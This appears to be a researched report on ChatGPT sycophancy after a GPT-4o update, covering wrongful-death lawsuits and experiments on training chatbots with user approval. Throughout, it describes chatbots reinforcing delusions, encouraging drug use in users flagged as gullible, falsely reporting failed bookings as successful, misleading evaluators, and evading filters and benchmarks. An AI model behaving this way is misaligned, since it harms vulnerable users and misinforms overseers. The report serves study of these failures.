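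Researchers usually test models through the API, because they can automate it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) checks whether this gives the same results as the ChatGPT website. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, the language model Kimi K2 played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered in 28 conversations each, half through the website and half through the API.

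Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3.

On the website, GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was three times GPT-5's. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often later, as the simulated user became more deeply involved. GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on.

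GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. Its harmful score was nearly twice as high, and it suggested outside help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved better through the API, but the gap was smaller. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed for the same version.

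So even a careful outside test can measure something that ChatGPT's users never encounter, or become inaccurate within weeks. Outside researchers could not test HH through the API, so they would have had to copy messages in and out of the website by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

Their study is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two assistants' scores for individual turns correlated only moderately (0.41). The simulated user may not have behaved like a real one. They used temporary chats, in which ChatGPT had no stored memories of the user. Because they ran the API tests in October 2025, the results do not measure HH, and GPT-4o may have changed since GG.

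### Allegations in court

The lawsuits contain excerpts from other private conversations, but the plaintiffs chose them to support claims that OpenAI disputes. The court rulings reported so far concern procedure and do not decide whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. He had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and gave him practical instructions in its last messages.

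OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, in a response quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. After his parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered 12 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed a product with a "sycophantic design" to market without adequate testing. The original request described eight cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five were wrongful death claims over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, including Adam Raine.

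The Decoder reports 13 coordinated cases. The difference may come from a suit over Suzanne Adams's death, which joined "a dozen other cases" according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

The California court may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, since traditional product liability law does not cover services. OpenAI has called it a "software based service". In an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features. The plaintiffs' description of sycophancy as a design feature fits that approach.

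Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges in a separate federal suit that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI argued that this suit should not proceed alongside the one in state court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the two suits' allegations differed enough for both to continue.

Two other suits concern GPT-4o at still later dates. The family of Austin Gordon, 40, allege that he became deeply attached to the model and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. Dupré (2026) reports in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* that after GPT-4o returned, Gordon told it he had "lost something", and it claimed to have "felt the break" too. He later killed himself.

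The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued in October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o wrote her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication and advised her not to tell her doctor about it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They point out that the Model Spec treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm rule, while its guidance on medical advice has less authority. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, but the company had not yet answered in court.

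| Lawsuit over the death of | When the conversations took place | Relation to HH |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Talk of suicide from March 2025, death in April | Began before its release |
| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | Weeks before August 2025 | After its withdrawal |
| Austin Gordon | August 2025 and later | After its withdrawal |
| Bowen Wan | Early 2026 | After its withdrawal |

Press and legal summaries do not connect any of the other coordinated cases specifically to HH, which is unsurprising because HH was the main version of ChatGPT for less than a week. The episode could still matter in court as evidence of what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o by May 2025.

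### The states

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent chatbot developers a letter demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as Moore and colleagues recount. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the subpoena demanded records on model sycophancy, user retention, health data, advertising and the treatment of children and older people. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with the attorneys general. The subpoena could reveal internal records that OpenAI has never published, though it does not establish that the company has broken the law.

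Florida sued OpenAI the same month, and eight more states followed on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

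The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints do not reflect eight independent investigations. The claim about motive also goes beyond the evidence from April 2025, which a badly chosen reward could explain without any intention to make people dependent.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Strong protests led it to quickly restore the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", as quoted by Dupré.

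Questions about GPT-4o dominated a public Q&A with Altman that October. He called it "a model that some users really love" and acknowledged that it had also harmed some users.

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It gave declining use as the reason, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

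The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because by then it was no longer the default and only paying users could select it. Even so, with 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 signed petitions about the retirement, and a researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep the model.

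Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. His account is as hard for outsiders to verify as many of the accounts of harm, but that is not a reason to dismiss it. The model's warmth may have helped one person while drawing another further into a delusion.

None of these people were asking for HH back. They may have valued GPT-4o's friendliness, writing or familiarity rather than its readiness to agree. But their campaign confirms that complaints gave an incomplete picture of what users thought. Some people loved a model that others had mocked for its flattery, and OpenAI would have heard little from its fans while it was still available.

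### Who could see the fault

The recruiter in Toronto could read ChatGPT's claim about his formula as easily as other people could read its praise for their joke business plans, but he did not recognize the claim as a fault. Nobody who might have recognized it, such as a friend, a doctor or a tester at OpenAI, was in the conversation.

In some cases, ChatGPT's advice may have helped keep these conversations private. It discouraged Adam Raine from telling his family, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Bowen Wan's parents allege that it advised her to keep her plan from her doctor. The model could have given this advice by going along with a user who wanted privacy, so it need not have been concealing anything itself.

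A user can therefore see a behaviour plainly while nobody able to correct it does. Correcting it takes someone who sees the replies, someone who recognizes what is wrong with them and someone with the authority to change the model. In April 2025, users on X saw the replies and recognized the problem, and Altman, who was reading their posts, had the authority to change the model. People whose conversations had gone strange had also written to him in March, but they wrote to tell him how wonderful ChatGPT was.

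## When the same kind of training produces misbehaviour that users do not notice

HH flattered people who were mocking it as readily as people who were in earnest, so its critics saw the evidence firsthand. If it had flattered only the people who enjoyed it and given everyone else plain, sensible answers, the people it pleased would have had little reason to complain, and the people baiting it on X would have found nothing worth posting. Users might also have missed a fault in something they could not see, such as whether ChatGPT had really finished a task.

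By the end of 2024, researchers had reported both kinds of failure in small models that they had trained to win approval.

### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used other language models to simulate the users, because testing on the public would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost every case before the feedback training.

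They built four settings in which they expected approval and good conduct to conflict.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for tickets or a table, but the booking fails out of sight | Report success, or put the user off booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
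| Political questions | Reveals a political leaning in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so none repeated within a training run. In each round, the chatbot answered a sample of them and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels, then repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

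This repetition can turn a rare behaviour into a common one. In an invented example, suppose the chatbot encourages a gambler in one reply out of 1,000, and each round of training triples the odds of such a reply. After seven rounds the odds are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ times higher, and about 69% of its replies encourage the gambler. In the experiment, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because new behaviour could arise only through random variation in the chatbot's replies.

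They call the result feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by influencing or misleading the person who rates, without serving them better.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, especially for therapy conversations, since many people who want to stop gambling would rate a chatbot higher if it helped them stop. So they divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users approved of encouragement to give in, and the others approved of sound advice. The chatbot also received notes, similar to ChatGPT's saved memories, that described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

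Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving appropriate answers to everyone else. These users fared almost as badly as when they made up a much larger share of the population.

The researchers showed two versions of the same man to a chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were gameable. In both versions, he had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to get through his shifts at work. Only the notes on his character differed. When the notes described him as dependent, the chatbot told him to take the drug. In the other version, it told him it wanted to challenge his belief that he needed it.

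A small calculation shows why training would produce this split. Suppose users give the following ratings, which are again invented.

| | Encouraging reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user | 9 | 4 |
| Any other user | 2 | 8 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 7.92, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A chatbot that encourages the gameable users and is honest with the rest averages 8.02. This is only 0.1 points better than honesty on average, but it is five points better in every conversation with a gameable user, and training acts on individual conversations.

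The chatbot can gain this advantage only if it can tell the users apart. With these ratings, encouragement pays when the probability $p$ that the user is gameable satisfies

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 4p + 8(1-p), \quad \text{or } p > 55\%$$

Suppose 90% of gameable users mention that they trust the chatbot completely, and 1% of other users say the same. A user who says it is then gameable with a probability of 65%, so encouragement earns more reward on average. If 5% of other users say it, the probability falls to 27% and honesty earns more, because gameable users are so rare that most of the people who say it are other users.

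Williams and colleagues tested how much the chatbot needed to know about users, this time with equal numbers of both kinds. When the notes mentioned only that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to use the colour, and learned faster than it had from descriptions of gullible users. They suspect that calling someone gullible makes a model more careful at first. When the opening messages were identical and there were no notes, the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was dealing with. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of conversations with the others.

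In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their share. A language model can talk about Paris even though only a small fraction of its training text is about Paris. By this argument, a service the size of ChatGPT could be at risk even if gameable users were extremely rare. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.01% of them would be 50,000 people, though only some would leave ratings. The researchers did not test the effects of number and share separately.

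Reviewers who read random conversations can easily miss this kind of misbehaviour. If a chatbot mistreats 2% of its users, someone who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it mistreats only 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. Staff who test the model by talking to it themselves would be even less likely to find the problem unless they thought to pretend to be vulnerable.

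### Why public tests missed it

Williams and colleagues also tested their trained models on three public benchmarks, fixed sets of test prompts with a standard scoring method. Two were sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. In the other, a user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics and says that they wrote it or like it. The third tested for toxic language.

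The benchmark scores hardly changed, often even for models trained entirely on gameable users. Some of the therapy and political models became slightly more sycophantic or toxic. The action-advice model scored as less sycophantic even though its advice became more harmful. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model.

The models also misbehaved on topics they had not met in training, and sometimes in other settings. The action-advice model, for example, consistently lied about bookings. Quiz questions probably did not trigger the misbehaviour because they give no sign that the person asking is dependent on the chatbot or wants permission to gamble. The researchers compare the learned behaviour to a backdoor, a response that an attacker trains into a model so that it appears only after a particular cue. In this case, users' ratings created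 the cue without any attacker.

A reader of the forum post asked whether the benchmarks would reveal the harm if the prompts included a gameable user's notes. One of the researchers guessed that the scores would then be much worse, but they had not tried it. They thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly with all its users' memories, though the tests would probably miss some of the harm.

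Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training. Even when these made up up to 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the problem was under control.

### The failed booking

In the booking setting, the chatbot can win approval without having to find gullible users. In one scenario, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. When the chatbot asks for details, the user gives the date and the theatre. The chatbot then sends a request to the ticket system, which returns an error because the database is unavailable. The user sees neither the request nor the error.

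If the chatbot admits that something went wrong, the user tends to give a poor rating because they have no tickets. If it falsely says that the tickets are booked, the user will probably be pleased and give a thumbs-up long before arriving at the theatre. Training then rewards the false statement and makes similar ones more likely.

More users, or more careful ones, wouldn't help, because none of them can see the error. But the developer can see it, because the conversation record includes the ticket system's response. A program could catch the false report by comparing that response with what the chatbot told the user, and a rating collected after the performance would reflect what happened.

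Sometimes the trained chatbot instead questioned whether the user should make the booking, or kept asking for details as though it had never tried to book. These replies are harder to judge because a good travel agent might also ask whether someone really wants to visit New York in bad weather. A reviewer would need to compare many conversations to notice that the doubts tended to follow a failed booking.

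### Filtering out the obvious cases

Williams and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the ratings but discarding the bad conversations before training, using GPT-4o-mini to identify harmful replies. The filters often reduced the harm, but none worked reliably in all four settings, and sometimes a subtler kind of misconduct replaced the one they removed.

Training seems to have kept rewarding the subtler behaviour in the booking and action-advice settings partly because the filter often failed to recognize it as harmful. The booking filter often missed it even though it could see the failed request and its instructions explicitly defined hiding errors from the user as deception.

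The therapy and political filters detected most of the harmful replies, and the therapy filter eventually discarded almost every conversation. Yet the chatbot learned to behave badly from the borderline cases that remained. The researchers think it extrapolated. If mildly indulgent replies consistently get better ratings than firm ones, a model can learn that more indulgence is better, even if its training data contains no plainly harmful replies.

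This would make training data much harder to clean, because a developer would have to remove unacceptable replies and also check which kinds of acceptable replies tend to be rated higher.

### Wrong answers that look right

A user may never discover that a plausible answer to a difficult question was wrong, whereas someone with false tickets will find out at the theatre. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators to test whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing.

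They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They tried two reward models for it, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments (task-specific) and one from votes on Chatbot Arena (general). They trained another small model to write programs and rewarded it when its program passed the two easiest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

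People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes per question. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
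| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing at random between the two possible answers to each question. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they had not become lazier.

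Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

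### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the reading task, which make the results weaker evidence than they first appeared that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. The reward model scored the arguments without seeing the passage they were about. The model in training saw only the opening of the passage, and GPT-4o estimated that in 86–88% of cases this did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model learned to give the same choice, A or B, about 98% of the time.

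A model in that position can't learn to be right, and its reward can't measure whether an answer is right. It can improve little except how convincing it sounds. Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment stayed at about 50%.

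They then cut the passages again but kept the other changes. The model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result also depended on the choice of model or the wording of the instructions.

The replication covered only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, which had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. They doubt that the fault explains most of the programming result.

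Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, since a busy person can't read a long article to check every answer. That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, but a much less convincing reason to hide it from the model in training, because a real chatbot asked about a document normally has the document.

The replication suggests that training for approval is still risky when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones or the task is beyond the model, because persuasion then becomes a better strategy than honesty. Honesty can be the easiest way to win approval when the reward can make that distinction and the model is able to find the right answers.

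### No intention to hide

Each of these results could occur without the model intending to hide anything. Training had rewarded the therapy chatbot for giving one kind of reply to gameable users and another kind to everyone else, much as training teaches a model to answer French questions in French. The benchmarks contained no gameable users, so the chatbot gave its ordinary, well-behaved answers.

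In the booking case, the false report keeps the user from learning about the error, so it looks more like concealment. But training selected the report because it got good ratings, and would have done so whether or not the model was trying to keep the error secret.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by asking a therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the notes described thousands of doctors who were certain that methamphetamine would kill the person, and the chatbot concluded that the doctors were wrong. It also quite often expressed willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own benefit, and in rare cases it gave openly harmful motives.

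This is weak evidence either way. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt in which they repeatedly demanded deeper motives. They had not trained the chatbot on written reasoning, so its reasoning may have been just an excuse for a habit it had acquired in some other way.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write bad code after a secret cue, but it did little better than chance on Wen's own model. That model may have had no internal sign of deceiving anyone, or the detector may not have transferred well to a different model. Either way, a tool that catches deliberately planted deception may miss errors that became persuasive through ordinary training.

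### Objections to the experiments

The users in Williams and colleagues' experiments were language models, and some of the situations were artificial. The booking system always failed, and in the action-advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then gave better ratings. The researchers concede this but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does. They also argue that their simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones, since 2% was enough.

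That reply gets good ratings. A few people in a hundred would plausibly give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that told them to have another drink. But the chatbot must also be able to recognize these people, and real conversations don't include notes describing the user as gullible. The versions of the experiment with fewer clues help to address this, but half the users in them were gameable, so even a vague clue was useful.

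The researchers also cited Wen and colleagues' work with human evaluators as supporting evidence. This support is now much weaker. Micah Carroll, who led the user-feedback study with Marcus Williams, also co-wrote the failed replication. He and his co-authors still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They question how much of it occurs when the ratings come from paid annotators.

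Another objection is that the models were small. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is small for a commercial chatbot. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A larger model should also be better at guessing what kind of person it is talking to. But its safety training may be harder to undo, and we can't predict from size alone which effect would be stronger.

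The mix of rewards may be a more important difference. Except in the runs with added safety examples, the chatbot was rewarded only through ratings, whereas OpenAI combined several signals. In the invented example above, a safety reward that took more than five points off the encouraging reply would make the honest reply score higher with gameable users too. But this would work only if the harmful reply were detected, and the filters often failed to do that.

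As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2% result with real users or a frontier-size model. Meta ran its live tests with hearts on real users but did not look for harm to particular groups. The closest later work is *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which varied the share of biased users among those whose feedback went into training. With 10% biased users, a model's rate of deception rose from 26.9% to 30.5% under one training method and from 27.9% to 31.1% under another. These modest increases in overall rates do not show whether the model treated biased users differently.

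Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases up to 2024 of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This evidence from outside the laboratory fits their theory, but those platforms offered artificial companions, which may attract more vulnerable people in the first place.

### How April 2025 differed

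The experiments suggest that misbehaviour is hard to notice when users rate the same behaviour differently in ways the model can predict, when they cannot check the facts, or when developers penalize the obvious form of a fault while approval still rewards a subtler one. One of these conditions can be enough. The booking chatbot misled all users without relying on differences between them, and the therapy chatbot's bad advice was visible to anyone who read the conversation.

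ChatGPT's users presumably differed in how much they liked flattery, and its memory feature could have helped a model tell them apart. Yet HH flattered users broadly, possibly because most of them liked it enough for general flattery to score well. This fits the A/B test, in which users preferred HH overall. If only a few users had liked flattery, training would have more strongly rewarded singling them out.

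HH may still have treated some people worse than others. OpenAI has not published a comparison of HH's replies to different kinds of users, and screenshots from people who were mocking it could not have shown such a difference.

Most of the famous replies were also easy to judge, but the private conversations sometimes involved claims that were harder to check, such as the recruiter's supposed mathematical discovery.

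OpenAI has not described any reward or release test in April that specifically targeted sycophancy, so nothing is known to have penalised the flattery and pushed it into a less obvious form. OpenAI later added such a reward by using a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, but this also makes a later failure less likely to look like HH.

Williams and colleagues recommend examining suspicious replies from the training conversations, because those conversations contain the cues a model may have learned to respond to. Normally only the company that trained the model can do this, since outsiders don't have the conversations or the ratings.

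## Whether training on approval changes more than tone

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have studied what the April training changed inside GPT-4o. OpenAI never released the model's weights, and users could no longer prompt that version after the company withdrew it. The remaining evidence is the replies people saved, which fit two interpretations.

HH may have had only a habit of using flattering phrases, or it may have been seeking approval and would have tried other means where flattery failed. These two possibilities are easiest to tell apart in situations where praise doesn't win approval.

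Training on approval might give a model only a habit of praise, or it might teach the model to seek approval through the work itself. Suppose a shop owner who can't read code asks for a program to total her invoices. A model with only the habit would praise her idea, then write the same program it would have written anyway. A model seeking approval would focus on what she will see, so it might deliver a program that handles her sample invoice but gets refunds wrong, along with a confident summary. Bad code isn't enough to show that a model is seeking approval, because it may lack the ability to do better. To tell the difference, a tester would have to repeat the request and add that an experienced programmer will review the result. The program should improve only if the model was seeking approval.

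Suppose a tester submits a short story and asks for brutal criticism. A model that praises out of habit would lapse into praise, while one that seeks approval would be brutal. The story should be a good one, because the approval-seeking model would find faults even in excellent work.

This prediction assumes that people who ask for harsh criticism reward it, and they may not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable replies more strongly in conversations where the user showed little openness to disagreement. A model trained on such ratings could learn to judge how much criticism a user will tolerate, whatever the user asks for.

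Finally, suppose a user who dislikes praise tells the model to stop. Under the habit reading, the compliments continue or soon return. Under the approval-seeking reading, they stop, but the model still agrees with the user's bad ideas. Any model that follows instructions would also drop the compliments, so the tester needs to check whether the model still agrees with bad ideas.

| Case | Habit of flattery | Approval-seeking |
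|---|---|---|
| Code the user cannot check | Praise, with code of the usual quality | Worse code when no one competent will look |
| Request for harsh criticism | Praise creeps back in | Harshness, even about good work |
| User who dislikes praise | Compliments continue | Compliments stop, undeserved agreement continues |

The saved replies suggest habit more than approval-seeking, since HH complimented even a user who complained about its praise and others who were mocking it. But a model that sought approval clumsily might have done the same. The invoice case would be the most informative of the three, but nobody has published such a comparison for HH.

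Training against flattery could also teach a model to hide it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that a developer who tries to remove sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious" (Goldman, 2025).

### Following the user's opinion

The habit reading is too narrow if it covers only phrases, because HH also endorsed bad plans. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes surface sycophancy, such as inserting "you're right that", from a deeper kind in which a model builds arguments around the user's beliefs and leaves out the counterevidence. But the deeper kind is still a form of agreement, and an approval-seeking model would stop agreeing with a user who rewarded disagreement.

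Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked Starling-LM, a small open model, for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The feedback was more positive 70% of the time when the user claimed to like the poem, and more negative 93% of the time when the user claimed to dislike it.

A habit of echoing the user's opinion could produce the second figure without any aim of winning approval, but a fixed habit of praise could not. Papadatos and Freedman also found that choosing replies by their score from Starling's own reward model did not make the feedback more sycophantic. They suggest that this reward model may have been too small to learn a preference for sycophantic replies, or that its synthetic training data may not have contained one.

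More sycophancy does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different sets of instructions and with none. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to be objective, 59.6% with no instructions, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and 198 others get feedback from one on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but they did not rate the openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the uninstructed model. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed a small difference, but extreme deference did not obviously improve ratings. A model that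 was good at seeking approval from these users might therefore have behaved much like an ordinary chatbot, so how much a model flatters users is a poor measure of how much it seeks their approval.

### One trait or several

If sycophancy is a single trait, a visible rise in praise would be a sign that other sycophantic behaviors may have increased too, but if it is several traits, training could increase one without changing the others.

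*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tests this in open models using their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To get a direction for a behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations for replies that showed it and subtracted the average for replies that did not. Adding that direction to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the model's layers. The rates of the other two behaviours, praise and correct agreement, changed by at most about 1 point.

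Correct and false agreement had nearly the same direction in the model's early layers, but their directions were almost unrelated by layer 25. Praise had a separate direction from both in nearly every layer. The separation was less clean in a small Llama model, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed one form of agreement by 7.9. The main tests used simple sums and facts with artificial compliments added, and there was no collection of natural flattering replies to check the praise result against.

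False agreement may have more than one mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models that answered science questions correctly until the user named a wrong answer. It traced the influence of the user's opinion to a set of attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another. In Llama, disabling a few of these heads removed most of the false agreement with little loss of accuracy. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the correct answer.

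Excessive praise also varies with the subject of conversation. *Sycophantic Praise* counts praise as excessive if it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability deserve. GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 15.1% of all replies but 53.9% of those about moral reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 41.9% in moral reasoning and 0.3% in chemistry. A habit tied to certain subjects explains this wide gap more easily than a steady drive for approval does, although people may reward praise more when discussing morals than when discussing chemistry.

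*The Social Sycophancy Scale* collected ratings of chatbot conversations from 877 ordinary people and found three related qualities: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The data also fitted a single underlying trait. But in the studies that established the scale, the sycophantic chatbots were told to be both agreeable and flattering, so it is not surprising that the ratings of the two were correlated.

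Together, these experiments make it plausible that training could increase praise without changing much else, but they do not rule out approval-seeking. An ambitious employee may compliment the boss and also hide mistakes, using separate skills for the same aim. Similarly, researchers can switch off a model's praise without learning whether the model seeks approval.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods for making a model's answers more consistent reliably reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. If a single disposition to score well caused both, we would expect them to rise or fall together. The researchers offer a simpler explanation, which is that agreeing with the user works almost anywhere, while a hack tends to fit one particular test. The sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the hacks varied widely.

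### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, changed only the tone of the training text and measured what else changed. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each reply more warmly without altering its meaning or accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this is the experiment that tested the model closest to HH.

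The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, general facts, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew when the user seemed sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
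| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These are averages across models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the content of the training data, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong, much as OpenAI saw good offline results for HH.

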